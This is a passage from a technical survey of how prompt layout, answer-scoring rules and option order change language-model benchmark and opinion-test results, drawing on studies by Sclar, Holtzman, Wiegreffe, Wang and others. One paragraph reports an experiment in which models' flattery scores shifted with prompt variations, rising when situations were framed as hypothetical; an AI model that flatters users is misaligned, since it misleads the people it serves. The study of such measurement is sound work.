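Sclar and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Most prompts were *few-shot*, meaning they included one or five solved examples before the real question. The researchers kept the examples and their order fixed.

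With only 10 formats per task, the median spread across the Llama 2 and Falcon settings was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. Using a larger model, an instruction-tuned model or more examples did not get rid of the problem. For the two models that were expensive to run, the researchers used FormatSpread with 320 formats:

| Model | Median spread | Spread in the top quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
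|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 17.1 points | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 points | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |

GPT-3.5's answers seem to change much less, but the comparison is only a rough one because OpenAI did not provide all the model's probabilities and the researchers had to score it by a different method.

Later papers tend to quote the largest gap. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) both cite the figure of up to 76 points from the original study's abstract. The median gap of 7.5 points is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect from an ordinary task on models of that generation.

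Some extreme cases came from a single change. In one task, the model had to say whether a short passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four equally common answers would get 25%, so with the colons in place, something must have pushed the model towards wrong labels, perhaps towards the same one every time.

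Layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so a significance test under one format would not have revealed the problem. Agreeing on a single good format would not solve this, because a format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance.

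### Why no one feature explains the differences

The researchers looked for features that make a format good or bad. They ran the smallest Llama 2 model with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks, grouped the formats by one feature at a time, and compared the middle half of each group's accuracies. These ranges did not overlap for at least two groups in 43% of tasks for the separator after the descriptor, 45% for the kind of numbering, 3% for capitalization, and 0% for the brackets around option labels. Under a stricter criterion, which compared nearly the whole range of each group, separators made a clear difference in 22% of tasks and numbering in 10%.

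Capitals can still change accuracy a good deal in a particular prompt, but not in a consistent direction. Putting "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" into lower case raised accuracy by 10 points in one task, while putting "Passage" and "Answer" into capitals raised it by 7 points in another. Within a task, the effect also depends on the rest of the format, so it tends to disappear when averaged over many formats.

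The effects of small formatting changes also don't add up smoothly. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, changing one feature at each step, and checked whether accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both. This happened in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three different numbers in random order will steadily rise or fall a third of the time, so the chains looked no more orderly than random draws. This is why FormatSpread samples from the whole set of formats instead of starting with one and improving it step by step. An evaluator who tries one alternative layout and sees no change has therefore learned little about the effect of the next one.

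The way models break up text may be part of the explanation. A space or line break can merge with neighbouring characters into a different token, so two prompts that look almost the same to a person can become quite different token sequences. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model with 7 billion parameters scored from 0 to 34% on a programming test across nine versions of the prompt, and two endings that contained a line break brought its score close to zero.

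### Is the fault in the model or in the scoring?

The 4.3% on the stereotype task depends on how the researchers read the model's answer. They used *probability ranking*, which takes whichever permitted answer has the highest probability, much as first-token scoring does. They also tried *exact prefix matching*, where the model writes a reply and a program checks whether it starts with the correct answer. By that method, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%), so the two colons had not made the model unable to do the task.

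Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording as well as layout. Where they could, they scored the answers in two ways. One was the usual automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options. For the other, a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

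On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models were also much more consistent across templates with the judge, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. The two methods were about equally stable on a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic method already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer.

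In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) attributes much of the effect of layout to replies that the scoring program can't read. He put questions to four models in five wrappers, such as plain text or a request for JSON, a strict data format. The average gap between a model's best and worst wrapper ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 to 76.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually put a line of formatting code before its answer, which made 97% of its replies unreadable to the program, and its accuracy fell to 0.7%. Mehta also cut replies off after 24 tokens, which left very little room in the wrapper that asked for reasoning before the answer. This probably widened some of the gaps.

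These results are a good reason to distrust the largest spreads. They also matter for opinion tests, because first-token scoring relies on the kind of probability comparison that Hua and colleagues found so unstable. Accuracy tests usually mark an unreadable reply as wrong, but opinion tests often treat it as missing, so a layout that produces unreadable replies changes which items count toward the opinion score.

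But better scoring doesn't make the individual answers stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions, so the template made a difference on about a quarter of them. The share of stable questions ranged from 52% to 88% across the benchmarks. Gemma 2's average on the science questions barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out, but whether its answer was right depended on the template for 14% of the questions in the sample.

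That cancelling helps someone comparing benchmark averages. It is less helpful to a journalist who wants to report that a model supports a wealth tax, because that claim depends on a single item.

### Newer models

Changing a single character in the prompt could still shift the scores of some 2024 models substantially. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Scores varied by 18.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 16.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", although its average of 69.3% suggests that the question mark was unusually bad. The researchers could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the character. Opinion tests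 usually contain no solved examples, partly because an example would suggest an opinion, so this weakness shouldn't affect most of them.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of an opinion test. It uses multiple-choice questions without examples and includes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its "prompt padding" category adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of a prompt, and its word-level category includes typos and split words. The table gives the difference between the best and worst version in each category, averaged over six benchmarks.

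| Model | Padding | Typos and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Padding made much less difference to the two commercial models than to the small open ones, while typos hurt all of them by similar amounts. The researchers ran each test once and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The effects of combined changes were again hard to predict. On Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, some pairs of changes did far more damage than either change alone, and the order of the changes mattered.

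Other tests on recent models give similar results. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares five ways of dividing a long prompt into segments, including XML tags and Markdown headings, and finds a spread of 2.6 points for Gemma 4 and 3.7 for Qwen 3.6. Layout therefore seems to change capable models' average accuracy by a few points. That is much less than on GPT-3.5's worst tasks, but less clearly an improvement on its median spread of 6.4 points, because that figure comes from 320 formats and the newer ones come from only a handful.

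Alignment evaluations, which test models for traits like dishonesty and flattery, resemble opinion tests more closely than knowledge tests do because they score behaviour. In a small experiment in 2026, 14 models responded to two or three base prompts per trait and to 26 kinds of variation on them, from typos to changes of tone. For almost every model, the variations changed the flattery scores more than repeating the original prompt did. The results for honesty and persuasion were less clear. More capable models were not reliably steadier, and light edits did not reliably change scores less than heavy ones. The only consistent effect was that presenting a situation as hypothetical increased flattery, but with so few base prompts, the experiment could easily have missed other patterns.

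### From accuracy to opinions

Spread can be calculated for any score, and Sclar and colleagues mention text length, formality and toxicity as alternatives to accuracy. For the PCT, the score could be the share of propositions to which a model gives the left-wing answer. If the highest share under any format is 40 of 62 and the lowest is 34 of 62, the spread is 6/62, or 9.7 percentage points. FormatSpread would use half its budget to search for the format with the highest share and half to search for the one with the lowest. Its Beta distributions would still work, because each answer is either left-wing or not, but a weighted coordinate on the compass would need a different distribution. An evaluator could skip the search, since running all 320 formats on all 62 propositions takes only 19,840 answers.

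When accuracy varies with format, the highest score shows what a model can do when asked in a way that suits it, and a lower score shows a failure. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so there is no such reason to prefer the format that produces the most left-leaning answers to the one that produces the least. An evaluator who gets two different positions can't dismiss either as the product of a bad layout, and one with an agenda could pick whichever looks worse for the model's developer.

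Correct answers also expose a model that is consistent only because it ignores the question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define one form of consistency without using correct answers:

f(g(x)) = f(x),

where x is a prompt, g is a change that ought to make no difference, and f(x) is the model's response. They warn that training a model on consistency alone could lead to trivial solutions, and they combine it with a separate standard for the responses themselves. A model that always picks the first option satisfies the equation for every change of punctuation. A four-option exam would give it about 25%, and anyone would notice, whereas an opinion test would just give it a spread of zero.

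A small spread can also hide reversals that cancel out, as it did in the science questions. Evaluators therefore need a measure for each item as well. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use the *variation ratio*,

s = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of versions of a prompt and f is how many of them produced the most common answer. If a model agrees with the tax proposition under seven of ten formats and disagrees under three, s is 0.3. The measure needs no correct answer. Lu and colleagues applied it to altered questions rather than altered layouts, and found that models were much less accurate where their answers varied more. It would be tempting to conclude that an unstable opinion is a less genuine one, but their result is about being wrong, which has no equivalent when a model is asked about taxing the rich.

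Whether layout affects opinions more than exam answers depends on how evenly a model is split between the options. Suppose a change of format lowers the raw score of "Agree" relative to "Disagree" by 0.5. If the model had given "Agree" a probability of 51%, that probability falls to 39% and the model's most likely answer flips. If it had given "Agree" 90%, the probability falls to 85% and the most likely answer stays the same. The evidence on which case is typical is mixed. Santurkar and colleagues found near-certain answers, which should be hard to change, but rewording the opening question reversed many of GPT-3.5's answers to the PCT.

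Direct tests of layout on opinion questions are rare. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) includes a check on one question from OpinionQA, in which the researchers changed how the options appeared, their order and the length of the prompt. The rankings of the answers stayed stable. But the check covered a single question and tested reward models, the networks that score replies during feedback training, rather than chatbots. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), models played the part of survey respondents answering questions about retirement and money. When they could give any number from 0 to 100, their answers formed a smooth distribution. When they had to choose a multiple of ten, the answers bunched around a few values. The average was too low both times, so the answer format changed the shape of the simulated opinions without correcting the error. (Larger experiments on option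 labels and option order, which later sections describe, found effects on political coordinates and survey answers too.)

Sclar and colleagues advise researchers to report a range of results across plausible formats when comparing models, and see value in doing so when exploring a model's biases. They accept a single format when someone is building a system around it. Their advice also suits opinion scores. A newspaper that ranks chatbots politically from left to right needs the range, because layout could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

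## When different wordings of one answer compete for probability

After settling on one wording and one layout, an evaluator still has to decide how to read the model's answer. If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can use *string scoring*, which means computing the probability of each permitted answer as a string of words and taking the most probable string as the model's choice. The model doesn't need to generate a reply. Unlike first-token scoring, string scoring uses the full text of the answer instead of a label, and the prompt often doesn't show the options.

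A model spreads its probability over every possible string, but the evaluator looks at only a few of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model that can answer the question correctly will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a far more common word that isn't among the options. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which may end up below "Puddle". Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition*, where a *surface form* is one of several strings that express the same answer.

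The result can therefore depend on which synonym the evaluator listed. When asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 ranked "Canada" below "USA" but above "U.S. of A." Similarly, on an opinion questionnaire, a model inclined to agree with a proposition may put its probability on "Yes" or "I agree" while the evaluator checks only "Agree".

### Three scoring rules

Let x be the prompt and y an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The simplest score is the *raw probability* of the whole string, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

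P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose. The *length-normalised log probability* compensates by averaging over the tokens:

(1/n) × Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

Some evaluators divide by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed *domain conditional PMI* (pointwise mutual information). It divides the probability of the answer given the question by its probability given d, a short neutral prompt:

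log [ P(y | x) / P(y | d) ].

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because", and for the bath question it is "? the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so a rare phrase like "Whirlpool bath" doesn't get a lower score for being rare.

### An invented opinion item

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the proposition "Large fortunes should be taxed every year", followed by "My view:", and scores the strings "Agree" and "Disagree". The numbers in this example are invented.

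| What the model might write | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Agree" | 12% |
| "Yes", "I agree" and other ways of agreeing | 35% |
| "Disagree" | 18% |
| "No", "I disagree" and other ways of disagreeing | 9% |
| Anything else, such as "It depends" | 26% |

"Disagree" has a higher raw probability than "Agree", 18% to 12%, although the model would agree 47% of the time and disagree only 27% of the time. Suppose the model gives "Agree" 2% and "Disagree" 6% after the neutral prompt "My view:" alone. Dividing each raw probability by its probability after the neutral prompt gives 12/2 = 6 for "Agree" and 18/6 = 3 for "Disagree", so the corrected answer is "Agree".

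Here the correction gives the same answer as adding up the probabilities of all the wordings, but this isn't guaranteed, because the correction doesn't use the probabilities of "Yes" or "I agree". If the evaluator had chosen another reasonable neutral prompt, "Do you agree or disagree? My view:", the model might have given "Agree" 30% and "Disagree" 20%. The ratios would then be 0.4 for "Agree" and 0.9 for "Disagree", so the corrected answer would be "Disagree" again.

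### What the correction did for GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 sets of questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 in several sizes. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, in percent correct:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Domain conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
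| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The new rule did best on most of the 16 sets. On OpenBookQA, where guessing would get 25%, switching to it raised the same model's score on the same questions from very low to more than 50%.

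HellaSwag showed the opposite result. Its wrong answers are machine-written sentences that stay on topic but sound odd on their own. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that a model can detect them by their poor coherence, which has little to do with how well they fit the question. On ARC Easy, many of the correct answers are stock phrases, which raw probability favours anyway.

The same split appeared in newer models. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing models, compared four scoring rules on 15 base models. For all 15, PMI was the best rule on OpenBookQA and dividing by the number of characters was the best on HellaSwag.

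It is less clear that competition between synonyms explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the COPA questions. The original version scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", which removes the competition because both scores are for the same string. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely. In the reversed version, the score stayed at about −12.

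That example shows directly how much a trivial rewording can cost an answer. The results for the whole test are weaker evidence. All three rules had identical accuracy on the reversed questions, which Holtzman and colleagues take as a sign that competition had been holding the older rules back. But the rules had to agree, because the length and the neutral probability of the scored string are the same for every option. A better check is whether raw probability improved once the competition was gone. It did for four of the eight model sizes, but for the largest GPT-3 it fell slightly, from 85.2% to 83.6%. (The reversed sentences may also have been less natural.)

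The correction also did little to reduce the effect of the question's wording. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts with the largest GPT-3 on a test of whether a text is positive or negative. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 15.7 points with raw probability and 14.0 with PMI.

### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned the idea into a quantity. Let L be the set of listed options, and for each option ℓ let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including ℓ itself. The amount of surface form competition is

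SFC = Σ [ P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x) ], summed over the options ℓ in L.

In the invented tax example, this is (47 − 12) + (27 − 18) = 44 percentage points. In practice nobody can list every synonym, so Wiegreffe and colleagues work out an upper limit from the total probability of the listed options, which they call the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA:

PMA = Σ P(ℓ | x), and 0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − PMA.

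It follows that competition cannot have changed the chosen answer if

1 − PMA < P(first | x) − P(second | x),

where "first" and "second" are the two most probable options. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has 55% and "Puddle" 35%. The remaining 10% could all belong to synonyms of "Puddle" and still bring it only to 45%. In the tax example, 70% of the probability is unlisted and the gap is 6 points, so the raw answer is unsafe.

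This check is useful for opinions because it needs no correct answer, and an evaluator can run it on every item. It doesn't show whether the missing probability belongs to synonyms or to replies like "It depends", and rescoring "Agree" and "Disagree" can't recover those hedged replies.

How often an answer passes the check depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, answers from OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, passed on just 0.2% of MMLU exam questions. Adding lettered options and one solved example raised this to 78%, and using eight examples raised it to 89%. For instruction-tuned models given the options and two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers on any of the three tests.

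### More probability on the options, but not more right answers

If competition were the main reason for wrong answers, accuracy should rise with the total probability a model puts on the listed options (PMA). Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models, three prompt formats and up to eight solved examples. On MMLU, the correlation between PMA and accuracy was 1.00 for Google's FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, both of which had further training. For OPT 30B and curie, a smaller GPT-3 base model, it was −0.84. Those two were most accurate when the prompt didn't show the options, which was also when they put the least probability on them.

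A further experiment helps explain why PMA and accuracy can diverge. Showing models the options without the question raised their average PMA on MMLU from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised PMA by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. So PMA mostly reflects whether a model has identified the form the answer should take. An opinion evaluator who finds 99% of the probability on "Agree" and "Disagree" knows that the model is following the format, but not whether the split between them is a good measure of its position.

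Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a flaw in PMI. It lowers the score of any answer that the model considers right for many different questions, because such an answer is already probable after the neutral prompt. When the questions ask for opinions, this helps if the model says "Agree" to nearly everything out of habit, since the correction removes some of the habit's effect. But the model may instead say "Agree" often because it was given a run of propositions it would also defend in an essay, in which case the correction penalises a real position.

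For base models, they recommend leaving the options out and correcting the probabilities. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend using lettered options without correction, since PMI correction usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models.

### Choosing a rule without correct answers

All of this advice depends on measuring accuracy. Gu and colleagues choose a rule for each test largely by checking which one gets the most questions right. An opinion test has no right answers, so researchers can't use accuracy to choose between rules that are equally easy to defend but can produce different opinions.

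Dividing by characters, for example, favours longer answers. "Disagree" has eight letters and "Agree" has five, so if a model gives "Disagree" a probability of 30%, "Agree" needs more than 47% to score higher. Gu and colleagues noticed a similar effect on a yes/no test, where dividing by characters slightly helped some models because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". Because of how the PCT words its social propositions, a rule that favours "Disagree" would make a model look more libertarian.

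Adjusting for answer length can also change how extreme a model seems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Agree" has a probability of 30%, "Strongly" has 15%, and "agree" follows "Strongly" 90% of the time. The raw probability of "Strongly agree" is then 13.5%, less than half that of "Agree". But the average log probability per token is −1.00 for "Strongly agree" and −1.20 for "Agree", so the length-normalised answer is "Strongly agree".

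Choosing a neutral prompt is just as hard. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that a neutral prompt without the list of options gave the wrong baseline, because a model has no starting preferences among the options until it has seen the list. But Wiegreffe and colleagues got lower accuracy when the neutral prompt included the list than when it didn't.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared string scoring, label scoring, written replies and two other methods on questions about irony, humour and indirect speech. The results varied with the method, and no method was best for all four models. They warn that the freedom to choose a method can bias published results even when nobody means to mislead, and suggest that researchers register their analysis in advance. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026),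 in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models under two set-ups and got largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the scoring rule, so the rule is only part of the explanation.

Researchers could choose the most stable scoring rule instead of the most accurate. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to a range of open models and read the answers in three ways: from the option label, from the whole string (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and from the text the models wrote. The string method's results changed least when they altered the prompt or options, though all three methods were unstable. Because a stable score can still be meaningless, they also had the models rate actions in everyday situations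 related to the questions. These ratings mostly correlated with the survey answers at between 0.1 and 0.3, and no scoring method predicted them consistently better than the others.

An evaluator can still score every item under several rules and report which answers stay the same under all of them. If "Disagree" scores highest on raw probability, on per-token probability and after the correction, the result doesn't depend on which of those rules the evaluator chose.

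### Lettered options and written replies

Listing the options with letters and scoring only the letters removes most of the competition between wordings, because the letters are equally short and have no everyday synonyms. Capable models also score much higher with this method. Gu and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 69.0% on a set of hard science questions with string scoring and 93.7% with lettered options.

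Some competition remains even among letters, because "A" with a space in front of it is usually a different token from "A" without one. Shen and colleagues found that scoring the wrong version could change more than half of a model's answers. The remedy is to add the versions up. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, do this for all tokens that stand for the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. (Letters bring problems of their own, including a mismatch with what the model goes on to write, which the next section covers.)

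Evaluators often rescale the probabilities of the options to sum to 100%, which can hide how small their original total was. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many readers out of 100 would answer a quoted exam question correctly, choosing from five permitted numbers. In one test of a small Qwen 3 model, those five numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, because the model was about to answer the exam question itself. Rescaling would still have produced a normal-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total before rescaling, which is nearly the same check as PMA. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median total above one half in all nine models tested.

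Grouping written replies by meaning avoids the competition between wordings, because "Yes", "I agree" and "Absolutely" all count as agreement. Sampling many replies at a temperature of 1 and counting how many fall in each group estimates P(G(ℓ) | x), which string scoring does not measure. In the invented tax example, about 47% of the replies would agree, 27% would disagree and 26% would do neither. This method takes more computing, replies can be sorted wrongly, and the estimates are somewhat noisy. With only five samples, for example, an answer that has a probability of 10% will fail to appear 59% of the time.

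### How common string scoring still is

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies score answer strings, but the method is still a normal way to test base models, and Qian and colleagues still prefer it for small ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, uses it for base models but recommends written answers for most purposes. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses it for open models and has commercial models write their answers, because those models' probabilities aren't accessible. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses Holtzman and colleagues' correction on three tests, including OpenBookQA.

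Scoring whole strings looks less common in research on opinions. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review, describes two main ways of getting an answer, from the probabilities of option labels and from text. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods for producing survey answers, none of which scored whole strings. Shen and colleagues, however, list scoring whole strings as one of the three predominant approaches to measuring models' values.

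This problem still arises in new work on beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives a model six ready-made replies to each situation and selects the one with the highest length-normalised score, without generating any text. The experiment uses the same replies to compare the model before and after training, so a reply that scores well only because of its wording should do so both times. A study that measures one model's opinions only once cannot make this comparison.

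## Survey questions: the first letter, the written answer and the order of options

Labeling the options with letters removes most of the problem of probability being split among synonyms for the same answer. However, the most probable letter may not match the answer the model then writes, and reordering the options can change either one.

### Two ways to read an answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token scoring with written answers on 414 questions from OpinionQA. They chose questions about public issues, although a few personal ones remained, such as why the respondent owns a gun. The six chat models were Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and Mistral's larger model, Mixtral.

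Each prompt had an instruction, a question and a list of lettered options, one of which was "Refused". Wang and colleagues used four instructions. The mildest was to select one option. The second was to select one option and give only a single letter, and the third was to start the answer with a single letter. The fourth included an example of the format, which ended with "Answer: C". They asked every question ten times with the options in different orders, and used greedy decoding.

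For first-token scoring, they took the most probable option letter right after the prompt. For the written answer, they let the model reply and used a classifier to identify the option it chose. To build the classifier, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a Mistral model on most of them. The classifier matched the human labels on 99% of the rest, while a program that only searched for a letter followed by a full stop matched them on 55%.

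### How often the letter and the reply disagreed

The two methods gave different answers 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2. The rate fell as model size increased, to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than Llama 2. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it.

Refusals account for much of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 refused in up to 51.4% of its replies, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining in its own words. But even if every refusal had conflicted with the top letter, about 15 of the 66 percentage points of disagreement would remain unexplained. The largest Llama 2 refused less than 10% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues found much lower refusal rates, 1 to 2%, using the probabilities of feedback-tuned models, but they tested different models, so the scoring method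 may not explain the whole gap.

Some of the other mismatches occur because the model starts with a polite phrase. One reply began "Sure! Based on the information provided" before naming an option, so first-token scoring would compare the probabilities of the option letters when the model was about to write "Sure". Another reply chose two options. A third said hunting was a "major reason" for owning a gun because the question listed it as a valid reason. The classifier could easily score that reply, but it's hard to see it as an opinion.

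When the prompt included the example "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 had "C" as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The options were in a new order each time, so a preference for "C" can't be a preference for a particular opinion. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the most probable letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

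### How 2% of the probability becomes 100%

Evaluators who use first-token scoring usually discard every token except the option letters and rescale the letters to sum to 100%. If P(ℓ) is the original probability of letter ℓ, the rescaled probability is

P*(ℓ) = P(ℓ) / Σₖ P(k),

where the sum runs over the option letters. Suppose a model has just read a proposition about a wealth tax, and its next-token probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

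| Next token | Likely continuation or meaning | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | "I don't have personal opinions" | 71% | Discarded |
| "As" | "As an AI, I can't take sides" | 20% | Discarded |
| "Sure" | "Sure! Here are some arguments" | 7% | Discarded |
| "A" | Strongly agree | 1.4% | 70% |
| "B" | Agree | 0.4% | 20% |
| "C" | Disagree | 0.1% | 5% |
| "D" | Strongly disagree | 0.1% | 5% |

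This model would decline to answer about nine times in ten, but rescaling makes it look like a firm supporter of the tax, with 90% of its probability on the two agreeing options. Although the arithmetic is correct, the result describes only the one reply in fifty that would begin with a letter. The rescaled figures are also sensitive to small changes. If half a percentage point of the original probability moved from "A" to "C", the rescaled figure for "A" would drop from 70% to 45%, but a user reading the replies would not notice the difference.

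Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had a similar problem when they put census questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most probable tokens, and for most questions none of the five was an option letter. The researchers had to add "Please respond with a single letter" to the prompt before the method would work.

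First-token scoring can also hide a complete refusal. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question on moral scenarios in the MMLU exam, but the method still recorded an answer to each one and gave the model a score for the subject.

Checking the letters' total probability before rescaling would catch the wealth-tax case, as it does for string scoring, but it can miss cases where the written answer differs from the most probable one. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models rated general statements on numerical scales and put nearly all their probability on valid answers. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote its most probable answer for 95 to 99% of the items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58% on some questions. Part of the difference arose because a model writes a number token by token, and its most likely first token may not begin the most likely number.

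### Which answer is steadier when the options move

Wang and colleagues measured consistency across the ten orders with *entropy*. If an answer appears in a share p of the runs, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the different answers. Ten identical answers give 0, eight of one and two of another give 0.72, and an even split between two answers gives 1.

| Model | Mild instruction: first token | Mild instruction: written | "Start with a letter": first token | "Start with a letter": written |
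|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, version 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, version 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Written answers were steadier in most models, with Mixtral as the exception. But the table counts steady refusals as well as steady opinions, because a model that refuses every time has an entropy of zero. Under the mild instruction, the model that refused most also had the lowest entropy for written answers. The largest Llama 2, which rarely refused, had a much smaller gap between the methods, and almost none when told to start with a letter.

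*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives a cleaner comparison because it includes Gemma, a Google model that rarely answered outside the listed options. The questions came from MMLU, so they had correct answers. When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for the first token and 0.56 for the written answer. Its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by the written answer. One reason is that Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so its choice came after the first token. Scoring the third token instead helped only slightly.

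In Mistral 0.2, the two methods disagreed on 10.2% of the questions, and both had an entropy of 0.52 when the options were shuffled. The methods give similar results when a model reliably begins with its chosen letter. Reordering the options also changed the written answers of all four models more than typos or swapped words did, so using the written answer does not remove order effects.

The researchers also tried PriDe, a correction that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities. In Gemma and the smallest Llama 2, where the mismatch exceeded 50%, the uncorrected written answers were still less biased than the corrected first-token answers. Adding "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the options changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of the questions, depending on the model.

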